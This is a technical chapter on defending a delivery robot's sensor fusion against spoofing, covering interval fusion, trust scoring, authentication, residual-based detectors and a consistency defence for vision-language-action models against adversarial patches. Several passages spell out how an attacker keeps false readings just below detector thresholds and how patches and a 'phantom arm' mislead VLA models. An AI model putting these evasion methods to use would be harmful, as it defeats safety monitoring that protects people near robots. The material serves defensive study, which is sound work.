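Some fusion methods make no assumptions about how errors are distributed. Each sensor supplies an interval that must contain the true value if the sensor is working correctly, and more precise sensors have narrower intervals. Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, combine these intervals using a rule devised by Keith Marzullo. If at most f of n sensors supply wrong intervals, the rule finds every point that lies in at least n − f intervals and returns the range from the smallest such point to the largest.

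Suppose three sensors measure the distance to an obstacle as 4.9–5.1, 4.8–5.2 and 7.0–7.4 metres. If at most one sensor is wrong, the true distance must lie in at least two of these intervals. Only the first two overlap, so the distance is 4.9–5.1 metres and the third sensor is wrong.

Suppose an attacker falsifies two sensors together. The correct sensor still reads 4.9–5.1 metres, but the others read 7.0–7.4 and 7.1–7.5. The same rule rejects the correct sensor and returns 7.1–7.4 metres, a narrow range that makes the estimate look precise. The robot would drive towards an obstacle that is 2 metres closer than it calculated.

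A single false sensor can degrade the result somewhat without being rejected. If the third sensor in the first example reports 4.5–4.9 metres, its interval overlaps the second sensor's from 4.8 to 4.9 metres. The result becomes 4.8–5.1 metres, which is 50% wider than before. *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion*, an earlier paper by Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, describes a check that discards intervals lying entirely outside the result, but the false interval would pass because it lies partly inside.

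How much a false sensor can widen the result depends on the share of sensors that may be false.

| Share of sensors that may be false | Greatest width of the result |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | The width of some correct sensor's interval |
| At least a third but less than half | The width of some sensor's interval, possibly a false one |
| Half or more | Unlimited, and the result may not contain the true value |

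Adding a fourth distance sensor would therefore improve the guarantee against one false sensor, even though three are enough to find the true value.

Attackers gain most by falsifying precise sensors. An imprecise sensor has a wide interval even when it is correct, so falsifying it adds little uncertainty. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that designers should protect the most precise sensors first. A Kalman filter often gives these same sensors the most weight.

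The order in which sensors report also matters, because on a shared data connection a compromised sensor that reports last can read all the other values before sending a false one. Ivanov and colleagues recommend that the most precise sensors report first, so that an attacker who controls one sees fewer of the other values. They tested this order in simulation and on a real ground robot. Adopting it takes little extra work if the robot's data connection already gives each sensor a fixed time slot.

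A sensor's interval can miss the result because of a passing fault rather than an attack. For example, a wheel that slips on a wet leaf can make its encoder wrong for a second. *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) studies how to distinguish such faults from attacks. The delivery robot should ignore a contradictory reading at first, and stop using the sensor only if the contradictions continue.

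### When several sensors count as one

All these guarantees depend on how many sensors an attacker can falsify, but one fault or attack may corrupt several supposedly independent sensors. This is called a common-cause failure.

This matters even for accidental failures. Suppose each of two sensors misses a car in 1 of every 1,000 crossings. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same car once in a million crossings. But if a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects both, they miss the same car about once in 10,000 crossings. That is about 100 times as often, although each sensor's own miss rate is unchanged. An attacker who can trigger the shared cause can choose when both sensors fail.

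For example, the charging-cable interference that Xiao and colleagues describe can reach duplicate sensors through the power supply. The table lists parts that the delivery robot's sensors might share.

| Shared part | What one fault or attack could corrupt |
|---|---|
| Power line | Every sensor connected to it |
| Data connection | Every sensor whose messages pass through it |
| Map | LiDAR position matches and the expected edges of the pavement |
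| Neural network | Every camera whose images it interprets, and the LiDAR too if it combines them |
| Clock | Any readings that the software matches by time |
| Firmware | Every sensor that runs the same version |

Three cameras may not meet the requirement for tolerating one false sensor if the same neural network interprets all their images. A printed pattern that misleads the network may hide a car from every camera, so the three cameras count as one sensor for this attack. Different networks trained on the same images might also share the weakness, so the engineer has to test the same patterns on all of them.

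A camera and LiDAR make a better pair because they measure different things. But they still count as one source if the robot merges their data in a single network and has no separate LiDAR detector. Position estimates from matching LiDAR scans to a map and from looking up camera landmarks on the same map would also both be wrong if the map were wrong.

If a robot sets its clock from GPS, a false GPS time could make the software combine a current camera image with an old LiDAR scan. The same car would then appear in two places, even though both sensors were working correctly.

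To find shared causes, the engineer can trace each sensor's data back from the final decision and list every component it passes through. Any component on two lists is a possible common cause. The engineer should then corrupt that component in simulation and count how many inputs change. The result may differ by attack. For example, GPS and LiDAR on the same power line count as one sensor against interference through the charging cable, but as two against a false satellite signal.

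### Fixed priority and voting

A fixed priority rule always follows the same input when two disagree. It is simple, quick and easy to test, and it suits decisions where the top input is hard to falsify. For example, an emergency stop button on the robot's body should always outrank the planner. But if an attacker falsifies the top input, the attacker controls the decision, even if every other sensor is correct.

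Voting removes this single weak point if enough independent sensors measure the same quantity. With three sensors, it tolerates one false sensor, and with five it tolerates two. The delivery robot has only two sources for its position and only two sensors that can detect a distant car, the camera and LiDAR, so either vote can end in a tie.

The safer response to a tie is to restrict what the robot may do until it has more evidence. The tie should not go to whichever sensor is closer to the robot's own estimate, because false readings may already have shifted that estimate, as in the take-over effect.

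### Trust that changes over time

A robot can also adjust its trust in each source according to that source's record. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes such a system for vehicles and fixed sensors that share detections at road junctions. A central computer combines their reports into one list of objects. MATE, the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator, gives a trust score to each contributor and each object.

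MATE first uses each contributor's LiDAR data to find what blocks its view and work out which parts of the junction it can see. MATE then compares each contributor's report with what that contributor should have seen. If a vehicle reports a pedestrian whom others with a clear view do not detect, MATE lowers its trust in both the vehicle and the pedestrian's existence. A contributor loses no trust for missing an object that a parked lorry hides from it.

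Each score depends on two running totals, α for supporting evidence and β for contradictory evidence. The average trust is

α / (α + β)

Suppose a new contributor starts with both totals at 1, which gives a trust of 0.5. After 18 confirmed reports, α is 19 and the contributor's trust is 0.95. If three contradictions follow and each counts as much as a confirmation, trust falls only to 0.83. MATE gives strong contradictions extra weight, so that contributors lose trust faster than they gain it. If each of the three counts five times as much as a confirmation, trust falls to 0.54.

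MATE can multiply the Kalman gain by the trust score, for example reducing a gain of 0.5 to 0.27. Without new evidence, trust gradually returns towards its starting value or becomes more uncertain.

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in simulated junctions with four contributors. When one reported objects that did not exist, MATE removed 94% of the extra error the attack caused. When two did so, it removed 76% on average. The error score covered wrong positions as well as missing and invented objects. In a third test, an attacker hid objects from one contributor. The combined list of objects was barely affected because the other contributors could still see them, but MATE quickly identified the compromised contributor.

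The second test does not disprove the limit of half. The false objects moved at random, so the two compromised contributors probably did not support each other's reports. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that coordinated attackers could reinforce the same false object and that the method is ineffective when few contributors can see the same area. They also did not test false claims about what a contributor can see.

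A fleet of delivery robots could use this approach to judge reports of blocked pavements. Cryptographic keys would confirm which robot sent a report, but a compromised robot also has valid keys, so the fleet would still need to compare reports from different robots.

Trust scores are less suitable for deciding whether to cross a driveway. GPS might have been correct for a thousand kilometres, and so have a high score, when an attacker falsifies it for the first time. The robot crosses a driveway in about 3 seconds, which may be too little time for the score to fall. The software should therefore reduce a sensor's influence when its record is poor, but still require an independent check when its record is good.

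### Keeping weak inputs away from dangerous decisions

Another approach classifies inputs by how easily an attacker could falsify them, and keeps the easiest to falsify from affecting the most dangerous decisions. Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021), in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a car whose interior thermometer should not affect steering or braking. They call the thermometer a low-integrity sensor and place steering and braking in the high-integrity part of the system.

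To check the separation, they build a mathematical model of the vehicle's software and physical movement, then make a second copy in which the chosen sensor can report anything. They try to prove that the high-integrity parts behave the same way in both copies. A successful proof covers every possible false reading in the model, not only those someone tried in a test. They applied their methods to models of an anti-lock braking system, the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software and a self-driving vehicle with a shared data connection.

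They also define a less strict property, robustness of safety, which allows the false sensor to change what the vehicle does as long as it cannot affect whether a stated safety rule holds. A vehicle with this property may still be unsafe, because the rule might fail even without an attack.

For the delivery robot, complete separation works between sign text and the lid, because nothing written on a sign should ever unlock the lid. It would be too strict for a stranger's shout of "stop", which should affect the wheels. The less strict property lets a stranger stop the robot wherever stopping is safe. Separation cannot be the only rule, because an attacker could falsify almost any outward-facing sensor, and a robot that ignored all of those sensors could not move safely.

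An engineer can approximate the proof by testing many different values of a low-integrity input, including absurd ones, while keeping everything else the same. If the text on a sign ever changes whether the lid unlocks, the designer missed a path between them.

### Letting one sensor stop the robot

An asymmetric rule requires less evidence for a cautious action than for a risky one. Either the camera or the LiDAR alone can make the delivery robot slow or stop, but both must detect a clear path before it enters a road. An attacker who wants to send the robot in front of a car then has to fool two independent sensors. The instruction ranking applies the same principle to instructions from strangers.

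Having the robot wait if either sensor reports a car reduces dangerous errors but causes more needless waits. Suppose each sensor misses a car 1% of the time and falsely reports one 2% of the time, with independent errors. Both sensors would miss the same car once in 10,000 times, but at least one would falsely report a car about 4% of the time when the road is clear. On a route with 20 driveways, about 55% of journeys would include at least one needless wait, though most waits would be short if the next readings were correct.

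"Clear" must mean that the sensor has a view of the area and detects nothing there. A LiDAR behind a parked van may detect no cars even if there are some on the road beyond the van. The robot takes 5 seconds to cross a 7-metre-wide road, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 69 metres in that time, so both sensors must be able to detect cars at least that far away. If a bend or weak headlights make this impossible, the robot needs another crossing place.

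The main objection is that an attacker now has to falsify only one sensor to halt the robot. This aim is realistic, and Ivanov and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the system to classify its state as unsafe without detecting the attack. In the interval example, one false sensor reduced the nearest possible distance to an obstacle from 4.9 to 4.8 metres. If the robot had to stop whenever an obstacle might be within 4.85 metres, that change would stop it, and the software would not reject the sensor.

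The objection is not decisive on a pavement, where anyone can already stop the robot by standing in front of it, so a false obstacle gives an attacker little new power. The harm is greater if one person can halt a whole fleet from a distance, or if stopped robots block the pavement for wheelchair users. The operator should therefore look for repeated halts at the same place and be able to reroute robots.

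The objection is much stronger in the middle of a road, so the robot should complete its strictest checks before leaving the kerb. If a sensor reports an obstacle during the crossing, the robot can stop and then move to whichever pavement both sensors show is reachable. An attacker who creates false obstacles in both directions could still strand it, though short crossings reduce this risk.

If the camera and LiDAR still disagree after 30 seconds about whether the road is clear, the robot should ask the operator or choose another route. It should not ignore the more cautious sensor just because time has passed. If it ignored the camera after 30 seconds, an attacker could keep a false car in the camera image for that long, and the robot would then rely on the LiDAR alone.

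### Authenticated signals

Authentication can show where a message came from and whether anyone has changed it. The sender usually attaches a short code that only someone with the secret key can calculate, and the receiver checks the code before using the message.

These codes take up space and time. On the basic version of CAN, a data connection common in vehicles, each message carries only 64 bits of data, so a code may not fit beside the reading. In *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jovanov and Pajic (2017) studied whether authenticating only some messages would be enough. They assumed an attacker who can change any message without a code and knows in advance which messages have one.

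Occasional authentication limits the damage because an attacker who wants to stay undetected has to keep the error small. Suppose the software raises an alarm when a reading differs from the robot's position estimate by more than 0.6 metres. If false messages have moved the estimate by 2 metres, the next authenticated reading will trigger the alarm. Jovanov and Pajic proved for linear systems with a Kalman filter that either the error stays bounded or the attack becomes detectable. In three automotive case studies, authenticating less than 10% of messages was enough for satisfactory control.

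When an authenticated reading differs greatly from the filter's estimate, the software should raise an alarm and must not discard the reading as an ordinary outlier. If false messages have already skewed the estimate, the filter might otherwise reject the one reading that could expose them.

These codes, like encryption, protect messages inside the robot but not the physical signals that reach its sensors. A compromised sensor that holds its own key can also attach a valid code to false data.

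Satellite signals need their own authentication. Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) on Europe's Galileo system became operational in July 2025, and civilian receivers that support it can use it for free. At that time, GPS had no equivalent in regular service on its civilian signals. A receiver described only as "GPS" may therefore not authenticate any signals, so the engineer should check whether it supports OSNMA and whether the feature is on.

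With OSNMA, a satellite sends its navigation data with a code and later releases the key for checking that code. An attacker cannot calculate a valid code while the key is secret, and once the key is public, the receiver no longer accepts new messages that use it. The receiver needs a roughly correct clock for this, and should not set that clock from the signal it is checking. The delivery robot also keeps moving while it waits for confirmation, and covers 42 metres if that takes 30 seconds.

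OSNMA authenticates the data in the signal but not the time at which the signal arrives. A receiver calculates its position from arrival times, so an attacker who records genuine signals and retransmits them with a delay may still be able to give it a false position. OSNMA makes spoofing harder, but the robot still needs to compare an authenticated position with data from its other sensors.

Receivers usually combine satellites from several systems, which can weaken the protection. If an attacker jams Galileo, the receiver may continue with unauthenticated GPS signals and report a good fix. The position filter should give such a fix less weight. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and correct its clock, so when at least four authenticated satellites are in view, the software can also calculate a position from those alone and compare it with the combined one. Tall buildings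 often block some of these satellites, so missing authentication is a reason for caution but does not prove an attack.

### A one-page policy for the delivery robot

This policy is for a version of the robot with separate camera and LiDAR detectors. The numbers are starting values that the manufacturer would need to test. "Clear" means the detector has a view of the whole area and finds no obstacle or approaching vehicle.

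| Action | What can delay or stop it | What the robot needs before proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Move along the pavement | Camera, LiDAR, a sign or a stranger's "stop" | No object within a metre on LiDAR, and a pavement edge detected by camera or LiDAR |
| Enter a driveway or road | Any of the above, or a position warning | Both detectors find the way clear for 2 seconds |
| Continue across a road | An object in the robot's path on either detector | Both detectors find a way clear to one of the pavements |
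| Change route | A sign, a stranger or another robot can suggest a change | A route the robot already has permission to use, or an authenticated message from the operator |
| Open the lid | Any position warning | The customer's code, and GPS and LiDAR positions that both match the address |

The following rules apply to every action:

1. Two sensors count as independent only if the engineer has found no shared part through which the attack in question could corrupt both.
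2. If the GPS and LiDAR positions differ by more than 1 metre for 3 seconds, the robot issues a position warning. It slows down, stays on the pavement and does not choose between them.
3. Where LiDAR has nothing to match, the robot compares GPS with the movement measured by its encoders and inertial unit since the last match. It issues a position warning if they differ by more than 1 metre.
4. If inertial data stops arriving or repeats exactly, a separate timer stops the wheels.
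5. A stranger's "stop" expires after 30 seconds if the way is clear. A disagreement between detectors does not expire, and after 30 seconds the robot contacts the operator.
6. After a position warning, the robot resumes normal driving only when a LiDAR match or the operator confirms its position. GPS cannot clear a warning about itself.
7. The robot records each disagreement with the raw readings from both sensors, the rule it applied and the action it took.
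8. Only the manufacturer can change these rules, through signed software.

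## Detecting false readings and recovering

The delivery robot's policy is to issue a position warning when GPS and LiDAR differ by more than a metre for 3 seconds. An attacker can keep the difference below a fixed limit like this, and in the open square there is no LiDAR position to compare with GPS. But the robot can also compare a position sensor's readings with its own wheel commands. If it has been commanded to drive straight at 1.4 metres per second, its measured position should move forward about 1.4 metres each second.

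### Predicting what a sensor should report

Akowuah and Kong's survey of attack detection for autonomous vehicles defines a physical invariant as a property that always holds for a physical system because the system's state changes according to the laws of physics. A detector can use such properties to predict the next sensor reading from the robot's last known state and its commands. The difference between the actual reading and the prediction is called the residual, r.

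A single large residual is weak evidence of an attack, since a GPS reflection or a bump in the pavement can also cause one. The detector therefore keeps a running total, S, and updates it after each reading:

S = max(0, S + |r| − b)

The detector treats residuals up to the allowance b as normal. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose the delivery robot has a precise GPS receiver that reports ten times a second, the allowance is 0.10 metres and the threshold is 0.5 metres. A reflection causes one residual of 0.40 metres, which raises S to 0.30. Normal residuals of 0.04 metres then each lower S by 0.06, so it returns to zero after five readings. A false signal that causes a residual of 0.30 metres in every reading adds 0.20 to S each time and triggers the alarm on the third reading.

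### Errors small enough to escape

If every residual is 0.09 metres, each is smaller than the allowance, so S never rises above zero and the detector never raises an alarm, however long the attack lasts.

The harm this does depends on where each prediction starts. If the predictions don't depend on GPS, a constant residual of 0.09 metres means that GPS stays 9 centimetres off. But if each prediction starts from an estimate that earlier false readings have moved, the errors accumulate. In the worst case, the estimate moves all the way to each false reading, and ten readings a second produce 0.9 metres of drift per second. A Kalman filter with a gain of 0.2 would reduce this to 0.18 metres per second, which would still cover the half metre to the kerb in about 3 seconds.

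An attacker who knows the settings can do slightly better by raising S to the threshold first. A first residual of 0.60 metres raises S to exactly 0.5, which doesn't trigger the alarm, and residuals of 0.10 metres then keep it there.

A second prediction that ignores GPS can catch this kind of drift. It starts from the last LiDAR match and adds the movement measured since then by the wheel encoders and inertial unit, as the robot's policy already requires where LiDAR has nothing to match. In the worst case above, GPS would be more than a metre from this prediction after 12 readings. But the prediction's own errors also grow until the next LiDAR match.

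### Control invariants and SAVIOR

*Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents a detector based on "control invariants", equations that describe how a particular vehicle, with its own weight, shape and control software, responds to commands. The researchers fitted a linear model to each vehicle using recordings of ordinary journeys. A small program in the control loop then predicted a quantity such as roll angle or steering rate, and averaged the squared prediction errors over a window of 0.5 to 4.7 seconds, depending on the vehicle.

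Tests of the detector covered 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, including four physical vehicles. Each combination completed 20 normal missions without a false alarm. In another 20 missions per vehicle, the detector caught every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average. The attacks falsified sensor readings, replaced motor commands or changed control settings. GPS spoofing on a real rover took 0.6 seconds to detect.

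These results are less conclusive than they look. The researchers introduced the attacks in software, and many were large. In the test that varied the size of random errors in the roll angle, the smallest range was up to 36 degrees either way. Twenty missions without a false alarm are also consistent with false alarms in as many as 14% of missions on that vehicle. At the end of each window, the model restarts from the vehicle's reported state, so an error that stayed below the threshold becomes part of the next prediction.

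*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) replaced the linear model with nonlinear equations of motion, which suit turning vehicles better because turning makes their movement nonlinear. It also replaced the fixed window with the cumulative rule, so the error total no longer resets at the end of a window when an attack is already under way.

On a drone, SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2%. The older method detected as many only when its false-alarm rate was about 40%. It had produced no false alarms in its original tests, probably because those tests used large attacks, which a high threshold can catch. Quinonez and colleagues also tested small constant gyroscope errors, which require a lower threshold. Detection rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the attacks.

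They also tested attacks designed to do as much damage as possible without raising an alarm. In one, the attacker falsified the drone's altitude reading for 20 seconds. The drone crashed without an alarm when it used the older detector. SAVIOR forced the attacker to use smaller errors, and the drone lost some height but recovered when the attack ended. As with RIPA's text filter, an average detection rate would not have revealed the attacks that always get through.

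For this reason, Quinonez and colleagues also compare detectors by how far an undetected attack can push the vehicle in 35 seconds, for a given average time between false alarms. The delivery robot's manufacturer could use the same measure. If it can tolerate one false alarm per robot per day, it should find out how far an attacker could move the robot towards the road undetected when the detector is set to that rate.

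An alarm shows only that a reading and a prediction disagree. In simulation, gusts triggered SAVIOR's alarm because its equations left out the wind, and adding wind sensor data solved the problem. A heavy parcel, a steep pavement or someone leaning on the lid could make the delivery robot's predictions wrong. Choi and colleagues suggest preparing a separate model for each load, which is practical if the depot weighs the parcels.

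They also argue that an attacker would find it hard to imitate normal readings without knowing the vehicle's planned movements. This protects a delivery robot less than most vehicles, because it follows the same pavements every day. Their suggestion that the robot occasionally change its control settings and make a few test movements is more useful here. False readings prepared for the usual settings would then no longer match the prediction. The test movements would have to be small enough not to startle people on the pavement.

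The choice of readings to compare matters as much as the rule for adding up errors. *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues, 2019) presents one detector that looks for abnormal output from a single sensor. It cannot catch an attacker who replays earlier genuine readings, which look normal. Another detector compares a phone's gyroscope with its magnetometer. An attacker would have to control the gyroscope with sound and the magnetometer with a magnetic field, and make their readings agree. The disadvantage is that the comparison includes the noise of both sensors. The delivery robot has no magnetometer, but its wheel encoders can provide a similar check on its gyroscope.

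No choice of readings helps if the attacker controls all the sensors and motors at once. Quinonez and colleagues exclude this case because their detector needs at least one combination of them that reveals the contradiction.

### Comparing a robot's arm with its image

Equations of motion can predict where a robot's own arm should appear in a camera image, though they cannot predict the whole image. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* uses this prediction to protect VLA models from adversarial patches. It focuses on patches that an attacker designs with a public model and then uses against robots doing other tasks. The researchers found that some of these patches produce features resembling a robot arm, while others suppress the features of the real one. Both kinds make the model misjudge where the arm is.

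The defence first calculates where the arm should appear in the image, using the joint angles from the robot's sensors, the dimensions of the wrist and gripper from the manufacturer, and the camera's position from calibration. It then marks the squares of the image that should contain the arm.

Next, it finds where the model sees the arm. Before the robot is put to work, the software learns the typical features of the arm and the background from 1,000 clean images for each group of tasks. During a task, it scores each square by how much more its features resemble the arm than the background, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The mismatch between the two locations is

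D = √(Σₖ wₖdₖ²)

where wₖ is the share of square k and dₖ is its distance from the nearest square that should contain the arm. If the model sees the arm only where it should be, D is zero. If a patch ten squares away attracts a tenth of the total, D is √(0.1 × 100), or about 3.2 squares.

When D exceeds a threshold, the software finds the squares that contribute most to the mismatch and hides them from the model one at a time until D falls below the threshold or the software reaches a limit. It never hides the squares where the arm should be. The model needs no retraining, and the researchers set the threshold without using any attacks. They added random patterns to clean images and chose a value that kept false alarms on these images below 5%.

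They tested seven patches against OpenVLA and three against π0, all in the LIBERO simulator. They also designed a phantom-arm attack, which adds a second, natural-looking robot arm to the camera image. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over four task groups with 100 runs each. The detection score is the chance that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

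| Model and attack | Detection score | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no attack | – | 68% | 68% |
| OpenVLA, seven patches | 0.990 to 0.999 | 1% | 63% |
| OpenVLA, phantom arm | 0.974 | 4% | 60% |
| π0, no attack | – | 92% | 92% |
| π0, VLA-Hijack patch | 0.998 | 21% | 89% |
| π0, two other patches | 0.986 and 0.998 | 79% | 92% |
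| π0, phantom arm | 0.950 | 45% | 83% |

The phantom arm shows the value of the joint sensors most clearly. Five older detectors that used only the image or the model's response to it often did well against patches, and one slightly outperformed the new defence on patches designed for π0. But the best of them scored only 0.78 against the phantom arm on OpenVLA, and the other four scored close to chance. A second arm looks normal in an image, and only the joint sensors show that the robot's arm is somewhere else.

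With its threshold fixed, the defence detected 97.8% of attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images. These rates are per image, so at 1.7%, a robot that checked ten images a second would raise a false alarm about every 6 seconds. This is acceptable only because the defence responds by hiding a few squares of the image, which had almost no effect on normal tasks. Stopping the arm at every alarm would make the robot useless.

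In the physical experiment, OpenVLA controlled an arm that had to put a yellow toy duck in a blue bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, but only 5 of 20 with a patch in view. With the defence running, the software detected the patch in all 20 trials and the arm completed the task in 16. With so few trials, the gap between 16 and 19 could be due to chance, and the true detection rate could be as low as 86%. The experiment used only one patch and one task, and did not include the phantom arm.

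To test an adaptive attack, the researchers then redesigned one of the OpenVLA patches in two ways, first to leave the arm's features unchanged and then to keep D low. In both cases, the patch became weaker as they made it stealthier, until it did no more harm than a random pattern. This is encouraging, but random patterns more than doubled OpenVLA's failure rate in Yin and Zhang's tests. The adaptive tests also covered only one patch design in one group of tasks, so a different attack might do more harm while staying just as stealthy.

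The detector still performed well when the researchers changed the lighting and background, and when they placed patches close to the arm. It also responded when they rotated the camera without updating its calibration, and a 5-degree rotation produced a detection score of about 0.95. An alarm may therefore mean that someone has knocked the camera, which also needs fixing, but in a different way from an attack.

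The defence misses a patch that hides the duck but leaves the arm's appearance unchanged, because such a patch causes no mismatch. For the same reason, a similar check on the delivery robot would miss a patch that hid a car. The robot also has no arm, and its cameras may not see its body. Its engineer could instead check whether lamp posts and kerbs shift in the image as expected when the wheel readings show that the robot has moved a metre forward. This check uses the same principle, but nobody has tested it as a defence for the delivery robot's planner.

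### If the joint sensors are false

The defence uses proprioception as its trusted reference. This is reasonable against a patch, because a printed pattern cannot change what a joint sensor measures. But it also puts the joint sensors at the top of the trust ranking, where a false reading does the most damage.

Suppose a joint sensor's reading is off by 20 degrees. The software then expects the arm in the wrong part of the image. The camera is working and the model detects the arm correctly, but D rises and the software treats the image as false. It then hides squares that look like the arm but lie outside the expected region. Those squares show the real arm, so the defence could stop the model from detecting it. The researchers did not test this case.

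Falsifying a joint sensor is usually harder than sticking up a patch, because the sensor is inside the arm. But sensors that measure a robot's own motion can also be attacked. Xiao and colleagues conclude that none of feedback control, sensor fusion or intelligent perception can completely protect against weaknesses in sensor hardware. Choi and colleagues cite an attack that used a magnetic field to falsify the wheel-speed readings in a car's anti-lock brakes. A delivery robot with magnetic wheel encoders might have a similar weakness, although the attacker would probably need to get very close to the wheel.

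A further check can help to show which input is wrong. The cumulative detector can compare each joint reading with the movement that the motor commands should have produced:

- If the joints match the commands but not the image, the image is the more likely problem and hiding part of it is reasonable.
- If the joints match neither, the software should leave the image alone and bring the arm to a safe stop.

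Even this can mislead, because an arm that has hit an obstacle also fails to follow its commands. Small errors will probably be the hardest to catch. When the camera was rotated by only 3 degrees, the detection score fell to between 0.85 and 0.88. A joint error that moves the expected region slightly should be about as hard to notice.

### Driving on an estimate

By the time the detector raises an alarm, false readings have already moved the estimate, and dropping the sensor does not remove that error. Recovery software can remove it by storing recent positions and restoring one from before the attack. The last moment when the running total S was zero is a reasonable guess at when the attack began. The software then updates the restored position with the wheel and inertial data recorded since that moment. A stealthy attack may have kept S at zero throughout, so after an alarm from another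 check it is safer to go back to the last LiDAR match.

Before dropping a sensor, the robot also has to know which one is giving false readings. It can identify an inertial unit that keeps repeating the same reading from that unit's output alone. When GPS and the wheel encoders disagree, however, the robot can't tell from the disagreement which is wrong, because the wheels may be slipping, and voting needs a third independent source. If the robot guesses, an attacker may be able to trick it into dropping the sensor that was right.

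Once the robot has dropped a sensor, software can estimate the missing readings from the robot's commands, its motion model and the remaining sensors. Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, tested a software recovery method on six vehicle systems, including a real quadrotor and a rover. They report that it safely recovered the vehicles from attacks on multiple sensors and prevented crashes. But an uncorrected estimate gets worse over time, so the engineer has to compare how long it stays accurate with how long an attack might last.

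Suppose the delivery robot drops GPS in the open square when its heading estimate is 1 degree off, and the inertial unit adds another 0.05 degrees of error every second. At speed v, the sideways error after t seconds is about

v(ht + ωt²/2)

where h is the initial heading error in radians and ω is the rate at which it grows. The table applies this at 1.4 metres per second and gives an event of about the same length for comparison.

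| Time without GPS | Distance travelled | Sideways error | Event of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 4 m | 0.08 m | Finishing a road crossing that is already under way |
| 17 s | 24 m | 0.6 m | Zhang and colleagues' average time to force a simulated car off the road |
| 35 s | 49 m | 1.6 m | Upper limit on the average time that successful FusionRipper attacks took |
| 57 s | 80 m | 3.4 m | Walking past a GPS transmitter with a range of 40 m |
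| 120 s | 168 m | 12 m | Longest attack that Shen and colleagues allowed |

If the kerb is half a metre away, the robot can rely on the estimate for about 15 seconds. Most of the attacks in the table last longer than that, and an attacker who follows the robot can continue indefinitely. The robot should therefore use the estimate only to reach a safe place to wait, and should not try to continue to the customer's door.

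The robot can go further if its camera or LiDAR detects the edge of the pavement, because it can then correct its sideways position. It still won't know exactly how far along the street it is. If the wheel encoders are wrong by 2%, the robot will be off by 1.6 metres after 80 metres and could stop at the wrong door.

Slowing down gives the robot more time to react to obstacles and shortens its stopping distance, but it also lets the robot drift further off course. At half speed, the robot takes 114 seconds to pass the transmitter instead of 57, and its heading error keeps growing throughout. Over the same 80 metres, its sideways error is 5.4 metres instead of 3.4. A limit on how far the robot may go without GPS should therefore depend on its speed.

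The same calculation shows that the policy's one-metre limit on the difference between GPS and the movement measured since the last LiDAR match can cause false warnings. With the errors assumed here, the measured movement would itself be a metre off after about 25 seconds, or 35 metres, which would trigger a warning even if GPS were correct. Letting the limit grow with distance would prevent this, but an attacker could then shift the GPS position further without triggering a warning. Where the street layout allows, it would be better to plan routes that pass something the LiDAR can match at least every 35 metres.

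### When stopping is dangerous

For ground vehicles, the simplest response to an alarm is to stop. Aircraft need other responses because a drone cannot hover safely if it does not know which way is up. The 2018 paper by Choi and colleagues mentions landing or releasing a parachute. Stopping can also be dangerous for a robotic arm, which may trap someone's hand if it freezes.

The delivery robot can stand still without any sensors, so the danger depends on where it stops. Suppose it is 2.8 metres into a road 7 metres wide when GPS and LiDAR start to disagree about its position. It needs another 3 seconds to reach the far side, and its position estimate will drift only about 8 centimetres in that time. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 42 metres in those 3 seconds. If both obstacle detectors show that the way is clear, finishing the crossing is much safer than stopping in the road to resolve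 a position error that hardly matters yet.

Losing the inertial unit is harder to handle. The policy's timer would stop the wheels, which is the correct response on the pavement but would strand the robot halfway across a road. The wheel encoders alone could keep it nearly straight for the remaining 4.2 metres. With the wheels half a metre apart and a 1% mismatch between their readings, the robot would end up about 0.2 metres to one side. The timer could switch control to a simple program that drives to the pavement and then stops. That program must not depend on the position filter, which may have stalled, and it must still follow the LiDAR stop rule.

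The table gives one possible set of responses, which the manufacturer would need to test.

| Problem | On the pavement | While crossing a road |
|---|---|---|
| GPS and LiDAR positions disagree | Slow down, follow the pavement edge to a place with room to wait, then stop | Finish crossing on wheel and inertial data if both detectors find the way clear |
| Inertial data is missing or repeats | Stop | Drive straight to the clear pavement on wheel data, then stop |
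| Wheel encoders and inertial unit disagree | Stop and check whether the wheels are slipping | Keep going if LiDAR shows the far kerb getting closer |
| Camera and LiDAR disagree about an obstacle | Wait | Stop, then move to a pavement that both show is reachable |

An attacker may cause an alarm on purpose, so the engineer should trigger each of these problems at several points in a crossing. In the first metre, reversing to the kerb may be quicker than continuing across.

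### Calling a person

Most of these responses end with the robot waiting for the operator. It should move to a safe place before it calls, because the operator might take 30 seconds to answer, which is too long for a robot to stand in traffic.

A spoofed GPS signal can also mislead the operator if the operator's screen shows the robot's estimated position on a map, because the marker may be on the wrong street. The screen should therefore show live video, the last position that LiDAR confirmed and the readings that disagree. The operator may then be able to identify the place from a shop name or street sign in the video.

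One transmitter can also halt many robots at once. If 20 stop in the same square and each call takes 3 minutes, a single operator needs an hour to deal with them, unless the software groups alarms by location.

False alarms use up the same time. In a fleet of 100 robots, one false alarm per robot per day adds up to 5 hours of calls a day. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false alarms, but would also let an attacker push each robot further off course without being detected.

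## Testing the robot and judging the result

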